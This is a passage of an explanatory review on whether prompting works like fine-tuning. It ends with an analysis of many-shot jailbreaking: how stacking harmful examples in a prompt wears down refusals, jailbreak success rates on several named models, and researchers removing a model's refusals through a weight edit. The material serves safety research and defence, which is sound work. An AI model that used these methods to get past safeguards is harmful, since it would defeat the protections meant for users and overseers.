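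Many current models have no b₂. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other weights that can absorb the second correction in models such as Llama, Gemma and Falcon. They tested this on Google's language model Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and changed the weights instead, the model chose the same tokens. At lower numerical precision, the simplest version of the update agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version agreed on all of them.

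The identity therefore holds in working language models. But the procedure for finding the update first runs the model with the full prompt and records its activations, then solves for weights that reproduce them. The update describes the prompt's effect and can't be computed until the model has processed the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues say that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm during a forward pass.

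### A different update for every query

ΔW generally differs from query to query because its formula contains A(x), whereas fine-tuning makes a lasting change.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that a second query gives A(x) = (0, 1) and that the same context turns it into (0, 3). The update for the first query is wrong here, because it leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The matrix [1 0; 1 3] fits both queries, but it also determines the result for every other vector. It turns (1, 1) into (1, 4), but softmax attention's output isn't a linear function of the query, so a third query might turn (1, 1) into something else. Larger matrices can fit more queries at once, but they have the same problem.

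Fine-tuning the restaurant's assistant on leaked recipes produces one new set of weights, but filling its prompt with those recipes is equivalent to giving it a new set for each question, and another for each further token of the answer. In the Gemma experiment, Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the update at every token.

An approximate fixed update may still exist. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact updates for a set of sample queries, then looked for the single matrix that best reproduced all their effects. They tested it on 100 other queries in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. When fitted to only a few sample queries, the matrix did worse on new queries than on those it was fitted to. As the number of sample queries rose to 100, this gap narrowed and the updated model's outputs approached those of the model with the full context. The theorem doesn't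 guarantee a good approximation, so how well this works has to be tested for each model and context.

### When the comparison with training has content

Dherin and colleagues also show that adding tokens to a prompt one at a time gives a sequence of implicit weights, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, in which each change has the form of a gradient step. But any sequence of weight changes has this form if one may choose the losses afterwards, for the reason given in their Remark 2.7, so this result alone does not prove premise 1.

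Suppose a weight goes from 3 to 7 and then to 2, for whatever reason. The first move is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −4W, whose slope is −4 everywhere. The second is a gradient step on the loss 5W. The same trick works for matrices. For any sequence Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ, choose the loss:

Lᵢ(W) = −⟨Gᵢ, W⟩ / η

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The gradient of this loss is −Gᵢ/η, so a step of size η adds Gᵢ. Lowering such a loss doesn't necessarily improve performance at anything. Unless it is flat, a linear loss can be lowered without limit.

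In the remark, Dherin and colleagues say the substance of their result is what the gradient measures, which is how much the next token changes the attention layer's output. If a token doesn't change the output, the update is zero. The gradient is therefore informative about the prompt, but the identity also holds for untrained networks, so it can't by itself show that a model learns from its prompt as it would from training.

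It says more when the loss is fixed in advance. Dherin and colleagues worked out such a case with linear attention, which the earlier regression example can illustrate. Each example is a vector (x, y), the new input is (3, 0), and the MLP is reduced to a single row of weights, W = (0, −1), whose first entry is the regression weight. The keys are the inputs times −0.1, and the values are the examples themselves. The context then contributes:

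δ = −0.3 × (1, 2) − 0.6 × (2, 4) = (−1.5, −3)

This gives Wδ = 3, and the formula for the implicit update gives ΔW = 3 × (3, 0)/9 = (1, 0). The regression weight goes from 0 to 1, as it did in the gradient step. The loss here is the ordinary squared error on the examples, rather than one constructed to fit the update. The update also no longer depends on the query, since the same change from 0 to 1 gives the right output for any new input.

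The forward pass matches one gradient step on all the examples together, because every error is measured at the starting weight. Training on the examples one at a time gives a slightly different result. The weight goes to 0.2 after the first example and to 0.92 after the second, because the first update has already reduced the second error. Dherin and colleagues chose the attention weights by hand in this case, and describe it as a proof that a model can implement gradient descent. The evidence that training can lead to such weights comes from von Oswald and colleagues' single-layer experiments and the proofs that followed.

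To test softmax attention, they gave a transformer trained on linear regression a growing number of examples and computed the implicit update at each length. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples by gradient descent. Test error fell in much the same way under both methods, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions. Unlike the identity, this comparison could have failed, so it counts in favour of premise 1. But the model had been trained only to do regression from prompts, so it is a more favourable case than a model that learned from general text.

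Another experiment by Dherin and colleagues shows that an implicit update can exist without settling down as examples are added. Their theorem also covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. When they replaced the attention layer with a recurrent layer of similar size, the context was still equivalent to a change in the MLP's weights. But the implicit weights kept fluctuating, whereas with attention each additional example changed them less than the one before, and they settled down. This fits with the poor record of recurrent networks at in-context learning.

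## Whether language models learn from prompts as they learn from training

Language models pick up tasks from prompts without being trained specifically to do so, unlike the small transformers in the regression experiments. Researchers test premise 1 on language models by fine-tuning a copy of a model on the examples in a prompt and comparing it with the original model when given that prompt.

### Attention as implicit fine-tuning

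Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, described GPT models as "meta-optimizers", which produce updates to themselves as they read examples. Their derivation runs the linear construction backwards. Without softmax, an attention head's output for a query q splits into a part from the query's own text and a part from the examples:

output = W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

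Here W₀ stands for attention to the query's own text, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at the i-th token of the examples. The sum Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ looks like gradient descent's update to a linear layer, which is a sum of errors multiplied by inputs. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients".

The values were errors in the hand-built regression layer, but in a language model they are whatever pretraining produced. The formula, like the implicit weight update, holds even for random weights, so it can't establish that the values reduce any useful loss.

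Dai and colleagues looked for evidence in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text-classification datasets. Each prompt held up to 32 labelled examples, and they fine-tuned a copy of each model on the same examples. To make training resemble prompting, they updated only the matrices that compute keys and values, and trained on each example once, in the order of the prompt.

They first counted the queries that a model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. Prompting with examples also corrected 86% of these in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. This overlap is less impressive given how accurate prompting was overall. On SST2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. A method that is right 92.7% of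 the time will get most of almost any set of queries right. The measure also leaves out every query that prompting corrected and fine-tuning didn't.

Another measure, SimAOU, compares how prompting and fine-tuning change the output of an attention layer. It is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with almost exactly zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also brought the models' attention patterns closer to those under prompting. In the smaller model, the average cosine between the patterns rose from 0.34 to 0.44.

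Random changes are an easy baseline to beat, because prompting and fine-tuning both improved accuracy on the same task, and two changes that do this may share a direction even if different processes produced them. Dai and colleagues also built an attention layer with momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent. It outperformed ordinary attention, but an analogy can be useful for design without correctly describing how ordinary attention works.

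### Untrained models score as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated these comparisons on the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in SimAOU. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before measuring how it changed. Let z be the output without examples, and suppose that prompting adds random noise r to it and fine-tuning adds unrelated random noise r′. If the noise doubles the length of the output, the measured changes are:

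prompting: (z + r)/(2‖z‖) − z/‖z‖ = (r − z)/(2‖z‖)

fine-tuning: (z + r′)/(2‖z‖) − z/‖z‖ = (r′ − z)/(2‖z‖)

Both contain −z, so their cosine is 0.25 even though r and r′ have nothing in common. That is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They then ran the same comparison on a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows must come from something else. Across five datasets, SimAOU averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. On a corrected measure of how attention patterns change, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained model 0.15, though the trained model scored higher on only three of the five datasets.

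Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that information flows differently in a forward pass than in fine-tuning. In a forward pass, the examples' effect on layer 10 can depend only on what the layers up to that point have computed. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 10 also depends on the layers above, because it is calculated from the error at the model's output and passed back through them.

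To remove this mismatch, Deutch and colleagues designed a form of training in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from its own error. The result resembled prompting more closely, with the corrected SimAOU rising from 0.10 to 0.17 and the similarity of the changes in attention rising from 0.27 to 0.34. Both scores are still low, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the gain came from the method's larger gradients.

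They also found that researchers had been using the term "gradient descent" for two different things. In the regression experiments, it adjusts a small formula relating the prompt's inputs to their labels, whereas in the work by Dai and colleagues it adjusts the transformer's own weights. A model could fit a small formula in its activations without resembling a fine-tuned copy of itself, so success with regression lends little support to premise 2, which concerns fine-tuning the model itself.

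### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Revisiting the Hypothesis*, objected that the order of examples often makes a large difference in a prompt but makes none in gradient descent on a whole batch, which adds up the gradients of all the examples. If the two procedures were equivalent, reordering the examples would change both results by the same amount.

Deutch and colleagues replied that training can also process examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 2), which no single weight fits. Starting from a weight of 0, a step of size 0.1 on each example gives a weight of 0.52 in that order and 0.56 in the reverse order. A single step on both together gives 0.6 regardless of order.

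This answers the argument in principle, but Shen and colleagues had also measured the effect of order. They gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied more across orders when the items were in the prompt than after fine-tuning, including with SGD and Adam, two common methods that can update on a few examples at a time. The effect of order in such training depends on the step size, so the result applies only to the settings they tried.

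Shen and colleagues also object to the hand-built weights in the regression proofs. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer small entries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a change of coordinates can fill in the zeros without changing what a layer computes. Shen and colleagues also followed the language model GPT-J through part of its pretraining. Its ability to learn from prompts stayed fairly steady while its weights kept changing, so an explanation that depends on one exact setting of the weights can't be right.

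Finally, they compared the outputs of fine-tuning and prompting directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples for 200 passes, sometimes changing all the weights and sometimes only those identified in the regression work. In some settings, fine-tuning came close to prompting in accuracy, but the ten most probable next tokens still differed substantially. Two hundred passes is a lot of training on so few examples. Dai and colleagues used a single pass, but it isn't obvious that either number is the right counterpart to reading a prompt once.

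### A grid of ten thousand questions

Confavreux and colleagues used a number task small enough to test every possible question. Each question is a pair of numbers from 0 to 99, so the pairs form a grid of 10,000 points. A straight line divides the grid into two sides, labeled "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers could set the line's angle, and they trained a fresh copy of the model for each number of examples, up to 200 per class.

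Prompting and fine-tuning were similarly accurate but produced different maps of the grid. With few examples in the prompt, Llama3-8B tended to extend a label along the row or column of a number it had already seen. It also had a stronger tendency to label pairs by which number was larger, which drew its line towards the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. Its line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true line was at 60 degrees. Fine-tuning also did better on some angles than on others, and the fine-tuned model was more confident in its answers.

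The order of labels in the prompt could override the task. When the examples alternated between the two classes, ending with the second, the model labelled every test point as the first class, even points that the prompt had labelled as the second. It was continuing the alternation regardless of the numbers. A longer repeating pattern of eight labels had little or no effect.

The activations differed too. Confavreux and colleagues recorded them for all 10,000 points at every layer and measured how similar they were for each pair of points. In the early layers, prompting and fine-tuning produced similar patterns. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the points had collapsed into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. In the prompted model, points with the same label stayed distinct in every layer.

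This matters for premise 1 because a forward pass that had the same effect as this fine-tuning would produce the same activations. The choice of fine-tuning method explains only part of the gap. LoRA reduced the collapse, but its activations still looked much more like those of full fine-tuning than those of prompting. Freezing the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores didn't prevent the collapse either. The same contrast between prompting and fine-tuning appeared in Qwen3-8B, and the biases towards rows, columns and the diagonal appeared in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

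Confavreux and colleagues conclude that prompting looks more like inference from habits acquired in pretraining than like literal gradient descent. They didn't test whether altering the activations would change the biases, so their evidence linking the two is correlational.

### Nearest neighbours

If a prompted model isn't running gradient descent, it might be doing something simpler, such as copying the labels of the examples most like the query. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with two standard classifiers. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the most similar labelled examples. The other, used to represent gradient descent, was logistic regression, which is like linear regression except that it turns the total into a probability. For each query, the language model and both classifiers received the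 same examples, chosen for their similarity to the query.

Narnoli and Surdeanu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With ten examples from AG News, a dataset of news topics, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.87 with nearest neighbours and 0.84 with logistic regression. They conclude that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours on average.

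The evidence for this is thin. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's figures across all six datasets average 0.49 for nearest neighbours and 0.48 for logistic regression. For Llama-3.1-8B with 20 examples, the order reverses, at 0.56 and 0.61. Each of these figures comes from 50 queries per dataset. The logistic regression was also a small linear model trained from scratch on word counts, without the knowledge that a fine-tuned language model starts with. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier might match better.

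The two descriptions can both be true. In the softmax layer that Dragutinović and colleagues studied, a vote weighted by similarity and one step of kernel gradient descent have the same formula.

A clearer result is that the language models and the classifiers tended to agree when people judged the examples relevant to the query. When the examples were less relevant, the classifiers did worse, but the language models could rely on what they had learned in pretraining. On SST2 with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier 72%. A prompt's effect therefore depends heavily on pretraining, which a comparison with a classifier trained from scratch can't capture.

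### Learning an invented grammar

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same model and a task that pretraining can't have covered. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught invented grammars to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each grammar produces strings of symbols, such as digits, and the models were given only correct strings, with no instructions. To test a model, they changed one symbol in a correct string so that it broke the grammar, then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct version. They summarised the results in a score that is 1 when the model separates correct strings from incorrect ones perfectly and 0.5 when it guesses.

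With 512 examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more, with averages for at most 32 examples ranging from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning scored higher in most models, although prompting was close behind in a few, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

Fine-tuning made up to 50 passes over the same strings and usually needed several to reach its best score, but repeating the strings in a prompt made performance worse. If each example in a prompt acted as a training step, a second copy should have acted as another step. Prompting was also sensitive to the choice of symbols, and did worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning worked well whichever symbols were used.

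Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the two methods found the same strings difficult. The correlation between their losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. With few examples, both methods still depend largely on the same pretrained model, which would make their losses correlated. If they were two versions of one algorithm, the correlation should not have fallen as they learned more.

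### Facts in reverse

The reversal curse is the sharpest difference in generalisation between prompting and training. A model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is. Berglund and colleagues studied this with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the training sentences gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name.

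*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* repeats the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and adds a version with the whole dataset in the prompt. The model was almost always right when prompted this way, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero, which is worse than guessing among the four answer choices. The dataset also included people whose sentences appeared in both orders. Training on those sentences had taught the model to produce these people's names after a description, and it favored their names whatever the description was.

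One possible reason is that training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes the description more probable after the name, but the loss does not reward predicting the name after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to the film's title and retrieve the name before it.

The weights can hold the reversed fact. In the same study, the researchers had a language model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training data, then added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrities, and better on several other tests. So the failure occurs because ordinary fine-tuning extracts less from the sentences than a forward pass does.

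The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on a dataset that described 110 kinds of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Plain fine-tuning got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to connect them with birds, even if it has never read "eagles are birds." Prompting still did better overall, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the training text.

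Other tests favour fine-tuning or neither method. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on grammars that differed from the learned one in one to five rules. The two methods did about equally well, and both coped only with the closest grammar. But on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalised better to unfamiliar data, as Mosbach and colleagues had found earlier. Ghosh and colleagues caution that such public datasets may already be in the pretraining text. Neither method generalises better in every case, so the evidence against premise 1 is that their strengths differ from task to task.

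### More than one mechanism

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that transformers with the same design can learn in context through two quite different mechanisms, whereas the comparison so far has treated in-context learning as one process. They trained two-layer models to predict the next symbol in sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from one of K chains.

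The model can do this by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence and counting which symbols followed them. It uses a pair of attention layers called an induction head. The first layer marks each position with the symbol before it, and the second finds the positions whose mark matches the current symbol. This works for chains that were not in its training data.

Alternatively, the model can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities from its weights. Gibson and colleagues named the circuit that does this a task recognition head. It averages information about neighbouring symbols over the whole sequence into a single vector, which identifies the chain. When they inserted the vector from one chain's sequence while the model was reading a sequence from another, the model's predictions followed the first chain.

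The variety of the training data largely determined which circuit appeared. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised the chains and recognised them. With more chains, models developed induction heads, although those trained on a few hundred or a few thousand could switch to recognition if training continued. Among 64 models that were trained on exactly 94 chains and differed only in their random starting weights, some memorised the chains and others developed induction heads.

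These models are tiny, and a Markov chain is far simpler than language. But the result shows that two models can both learn from context while only one gets new information from it. An induction head estimates the chain's probabilities from the prompt, whereas a task recognition head uses the prompt to select something the model has already stored. A language model might do either, depending on the task. Given alternating labels, Llama3-8B dropped the number task and continued the alternation, which suggests that one language model has several methods and that the prompt influences which one it uses. Premise 1 could then be roughly true of some prompts and false of others.

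### Whether a looser resemblance is enough

A defender of premise 1 can give up the claim that a forward pass literally performs gradient descent. They can still claim that its effects are close enough to those of fine-tuning for one to predict the other. None of these experiments rules out this functional claim. Shen and colleagues concede that the equivalence they tested, for every pretrained model and every well-defined task, may be too strong. Deutch and colleagues leave room for a weaker correspondence, in which only some layers do anything like gradient descent.

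Some evidence also supports the idea that language models learn from prompts as they learn from training. Narnoli and Surdeanu cite an experiment by Zhou, Frank and McCoy, who found that unlikely examples in a prompt influenced language models more than likely ones. We would expect this if the models were learning from errors, because a larger error means a larger gradient step.

The functional claim is hard to state precisely enough to test. If it means only that behaviour shifts further as examples accumulate, it is probably true in many cases, but a nearest-neighbour method would do the same. If it means that some version of fine-tuning matches the effect of the prompt, researchers can vary the layers, the loss, the step size and the number of passes until they find a match. Each choice they make after seeing the results makes a match easier to find and therefore less informative.

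To be useful, the comparison between prompting and training would have to predict behaviour on questions unlike the examples, where the resemblance is least reliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the same sentences about Daphne Barrington and the other celebrities either in its prompt or in its training data, and could name them from their descriptions only when the sentences were in its prompt. Similarly, suppose that a hundred leaked recipes make the restaurant's assistant give away the sauce recipe, whether they are in its prompt or in its training data. If the fine-tuned assistant also starts giving out employees' phone numbers, the prompted one may not.

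## Many-shot jailbreaking read as temporary fine-tuning

If prompts work the way training does, many-shot jailbreaking should be the clearest case, because the attacker supplies something very like a training set. Chen and colleagues call its effect implicit malicious fine-tuning and try to explain why the attack gets stronger as the number of examples grows. Anil and colleagues measured this effect of adding examples in 2024, on models that newer ones have since replaced.

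### A power law in the number of examples

Counting successful jailbreaks is a coarse measure. A model that complies once in ten thousand attempts and one that complies once in a thousand will both look safe in a small test. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the negative log-probability that a model gave to a particular harmful reply. This is the same quantity as the loss in training, and a lower value means that the reply is more probable. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

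average of −log P(harmful reply) = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it can't fall below. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. If α is then 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the negative log-probability from any starting point.

The law held for dangerous requests, for questions about malign personality traits, and for harmless questions when the replies in the examples were insults. For dangerous requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. Tests unrelated to safety, including logic problems and trivia, produced the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, and warned that, if so,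 it might be hard to block the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. Reformatting the examples moved the curve up or down but hardly affected its slope.

Anil and colleagues note that the loss in pretraining and fine-tuning also follows power laws. In the one-number model of compliance described earlier, each gradient step adds η(1 − p) to the log-odds. Once compliance is likely, the negative log-probability falls roughly as 1/(ηn), which is a power law with α equal to 1. A larger step size lowers this curve without making it steeper, so this simple model can't explain why α differs between large and small models, though networks with many weights can learn at other rates. Anil and colleagues also derived power laws from two simplified models of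 induction heads. Power laws therefore don't require gradient descent, and we can't identify the mechanism from the shape of the curve alone.

Examples that didn't match the topic of the final request also had to be varied. When the request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but a mixture of all the other harmful topics worked about as well as examples about deception. Fine-tuning one copy of the model on the discrimination examples and another on the mixture would show whether training has the same limit.

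### What safety training did to the curve

A defence can raise C, which makes harmful replies less probable at every prompt length, or reduce α, which makes each further example count for less. Ordinary safety training, whether by imitating good answers or by reinforcement learning, only raised C. How much protection this gives depends on α. If K is zero and α is 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples for the same effect. If α is 0.1, the attacker needs about a thousand times as many. This may be enough when the context window is short, but Anil and colleagues doubted that the protection would last, because attackers can add other jailbreaks to the prompt to bring the curve back down.

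Training aimed at the attack itself had much the same result. The team trained models to give harmless replies after up to ten harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30. C rose again and α barely changed. On prompts whose examples showed good behaviour, however, α went to about zero. The model already gave the good replies, so it had nothing to learn from more examples of them. A learner that learns from its errors would behave this way, but so would one that was already certain which behaviour the prompt called for.

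### How current models fare

Some newer models resist the attack in its plain form. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four open models up to 128 examples and then one of 1,404 harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, kept refusing almost regardless of the examples. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Google's Gemma-4-31B complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. Gemma 4 was released in 2026, so not all recent models resist the attack. Among closed models, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that harmful examples in a plain question-and-answer format never worked on GPT-5.4.

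*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two Anthropic models with six fixed ways of disguising a request, one of which used a few examples. Together, the six succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An automated attacker that revised its prompts based on the model's replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5.

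Developers' reports contain less information about many-shot prompts. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a five-stage jailbreak test with no many-shot stage. On a version of this test in Meta's later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the success rate was 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.5, 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these evaluations gives a separate rate for prompts with hundreds of harmful examples, so they can't show whether newer safety training has reduced α or only raised C further.

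To write the compliant answers in their examples, Dai and Patel used a version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed by an edit to its weights. The model's safeguard therefore withstood 128 examples in a prompt but not a change to the weights. The edit wasn't fine-tuning on those 128 examples, so this doesn't refute the update-rule claim. But it does show that a model's resistance to prompts is little evidence of its resistance to weight changes.

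### A drift in the activations

Chen and colleagues looked for the effect of the examples on activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first recorded activations for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and found the two directions in which the activations varied most. These directions gave them a two-dimensional plot with a harmful region and a harmless one. They then placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activations at the final token.

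The points lay in the harmful region with one example and formed a separate cluster on the harmless side with 16. The points for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell between these in order. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as cumulative, with each example pushing the request a little further across the boundary.

The map predicts behaviour imperfectly. Qwen's points had crossed over completely by 16 examples, yet its success rate in a larger test was only 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% with 256. The paper's main results give 39.5% for 32 examples, but most attempts failed by either figure. The map follows one fixed request, which may have been easier than most. Llama's success rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, but it should have been higher with 128 or 256 if the examples' effect accumulated steadily.

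Almost any explanation would also predict the drift, because the activations at the last position have to change if the reply changes from a refusal to an answer. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in what they ask for and in whether the model is about to refuse, and the map can't separate the two. The drift would be in the same direction whether the model took the examples as evidence of a compliant role or merely continued the pattern.

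A longer prompt can shift activations without teaching the model anything. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested this with a placebo, a matched change of context that didn't improve performance on the task, and still found a large average shift. Chen and colleagues' map shows only harmful examples, so it has no placebo for comparison. Harmless examples of the same length would provide one.

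### The two equations

Chen and colleagues support their interpretation with one equation about weights and one about activations. The first comes from Dherin and colleagues and applies the implicit weight update one token at a time:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + (Wᵢ₋₁ ΔA(cᵢ)) Aᵢᵀ / ‖Aᵢ‖²

Here cᵢ is the i-th token of the prompt, and ΔA(cᵢ) is the difference that token makes to the output of the attention layer. Aᵢ is that output when the model sees only the later tokens and the request. The equation, like the identity it comes from, holds for any prompt and has no term for the loss on harmful answers, so it can't show that the weights move in the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

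The second equation does contain that loss:

Z*(x) := Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ ∇L(i))

ΔZ*(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L(i)

Z(x; θ) denotes the activations that a model with weights θ computes for the request x, L(i) is the loss on the i-th of N harmful examples, and := means "is defined as". The second line follows from the first because, when the weights change slightly, the activations shift by about their rate of change with respect to the weights, multiplied by the change in the weights.

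The problem is that Z* is defined as the activation after a gradient step on the harmful examples. The second line therefore correctly describes the effect of a small amount of fine-tuning, but the disputed claim is that reading the examples in a prompt has the same effect. A proof would have to start from the activation that the model computes with the examples in its context and show that it equals Z*. The derivation instead assumes this equivalence, which Chen and colleagues say it proves.

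The equation also doesn't predict that more examples have a larger effect, because it divides by N. Suppose each example alone would move the activation by 2 units in the same direction. The average is 2 whether there is one example or sixteen. If the examples move it in slightly different directions, averaging more of them makes the direction steadier but doesn't make the shift larger. Chen and colleagues' formula for explicit fine-tuning adds up the gradients without dividing, which would give a shift of 32 for sixteen examples. But under the small-change approximation, a sum gives every example equal weight, whereas Anil and colleagues measured diminishing returns.

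The approximation is doubtful here because a change from refusing to complying isn't obviously small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't capture every detail of the architecture or safety training.

### A refusal placed after the request

Chen and colleagues used this theory to design an effective defence, which adds a single refused request after the user's own. On one set of harmful requests, it reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking as follows.

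| Model | No defence | One refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The rates for Llama and Qwen stayed this low as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. The defence did little harm to ordinary use. Llama refused 9.2% of safe questions that sound dangerous, up from 9.0%.

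Chen and colleagues explain the result as a second gradient step that cancels the first:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

However, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the activations at the request, and ΔZ_safe(x) is exactly zero. A refusal placed before the harmful examples can change those activations, but it hardly helps. The attack succeeded against Llama 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the examples, and 4.2% with it at the end, so the defence worked best where the equation's protective term is zero.

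The theory could still hold if the equation applied to the position where the reply begins. Training on one example at a time can also give the last example extra influence. But this doesn't explain how one refusal outweighs 256 harmful examples. Chen and colleagues suggest, though they don't measure it, that a refusal produces an unusually large and concentrated gradient because safety training has taught the model to answer many different harmful requests in much the same way.

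Anil and colleagues had tried two other defences against a prompt with 205 harmful examples. Placing refusals before the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing written warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. The warnings contained no question-and-answer pairs for the model to train on, yet they worked about as well as Chen and colleagues' refusal. Both effective defences put safety-related text just before the model's reply. If that text reminds the model to check the request, this would explain why Llama went on answering harmless questions, which simple copying of the last refusal would not. Such a reminder needs no gradient step.

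### Harmless examples in the same prompt

Dai and Patel tested what models learn from compliant examples by mixing harmful ones with ordinary requests that were answered helpfully. If models learned only that the assistant complies, only the total number of examples should matter. The results ruled this out for all four models, although the effect in GPT-OSS-20B was small.

They then held the number of harmful examples fixed, added harmless ones, and fitted this formula to the results:

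log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means harmless examples protect the model. β₂ was −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B. With natural logarithms, Gemma's value means 31 harmless examples halve the odds of complying. β₂ was indistinguishable from zero for OLMo-3.1-32B and slightly positive (0.03) for GPT-OSS-20B.

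Training on harmless examples can have the opposite effect, weakening refusals, as it did in Qi and colleagues' experiments with Alpaca. The comparison is loose because the models differed and Dai and Patel's prompts also contained harmful examples. Harmless text in a prompt can weaken refusals too, as in the long-context tests mentioned earlier. Still, a theory that treats a prompt as a training set should predict when harmless examples help and when they hurt.

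The effect of harmless examples seems to depend on the model's earlier training. Dai and Patel repeated the test on versions of OLMo saved at successive stages of training. After OLMo was trained to imitate example answers, harmless examples made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, with a β₂ of 0.09. After it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was gone. This is compatible with gradient descent, whose result also depends on the starting weights.

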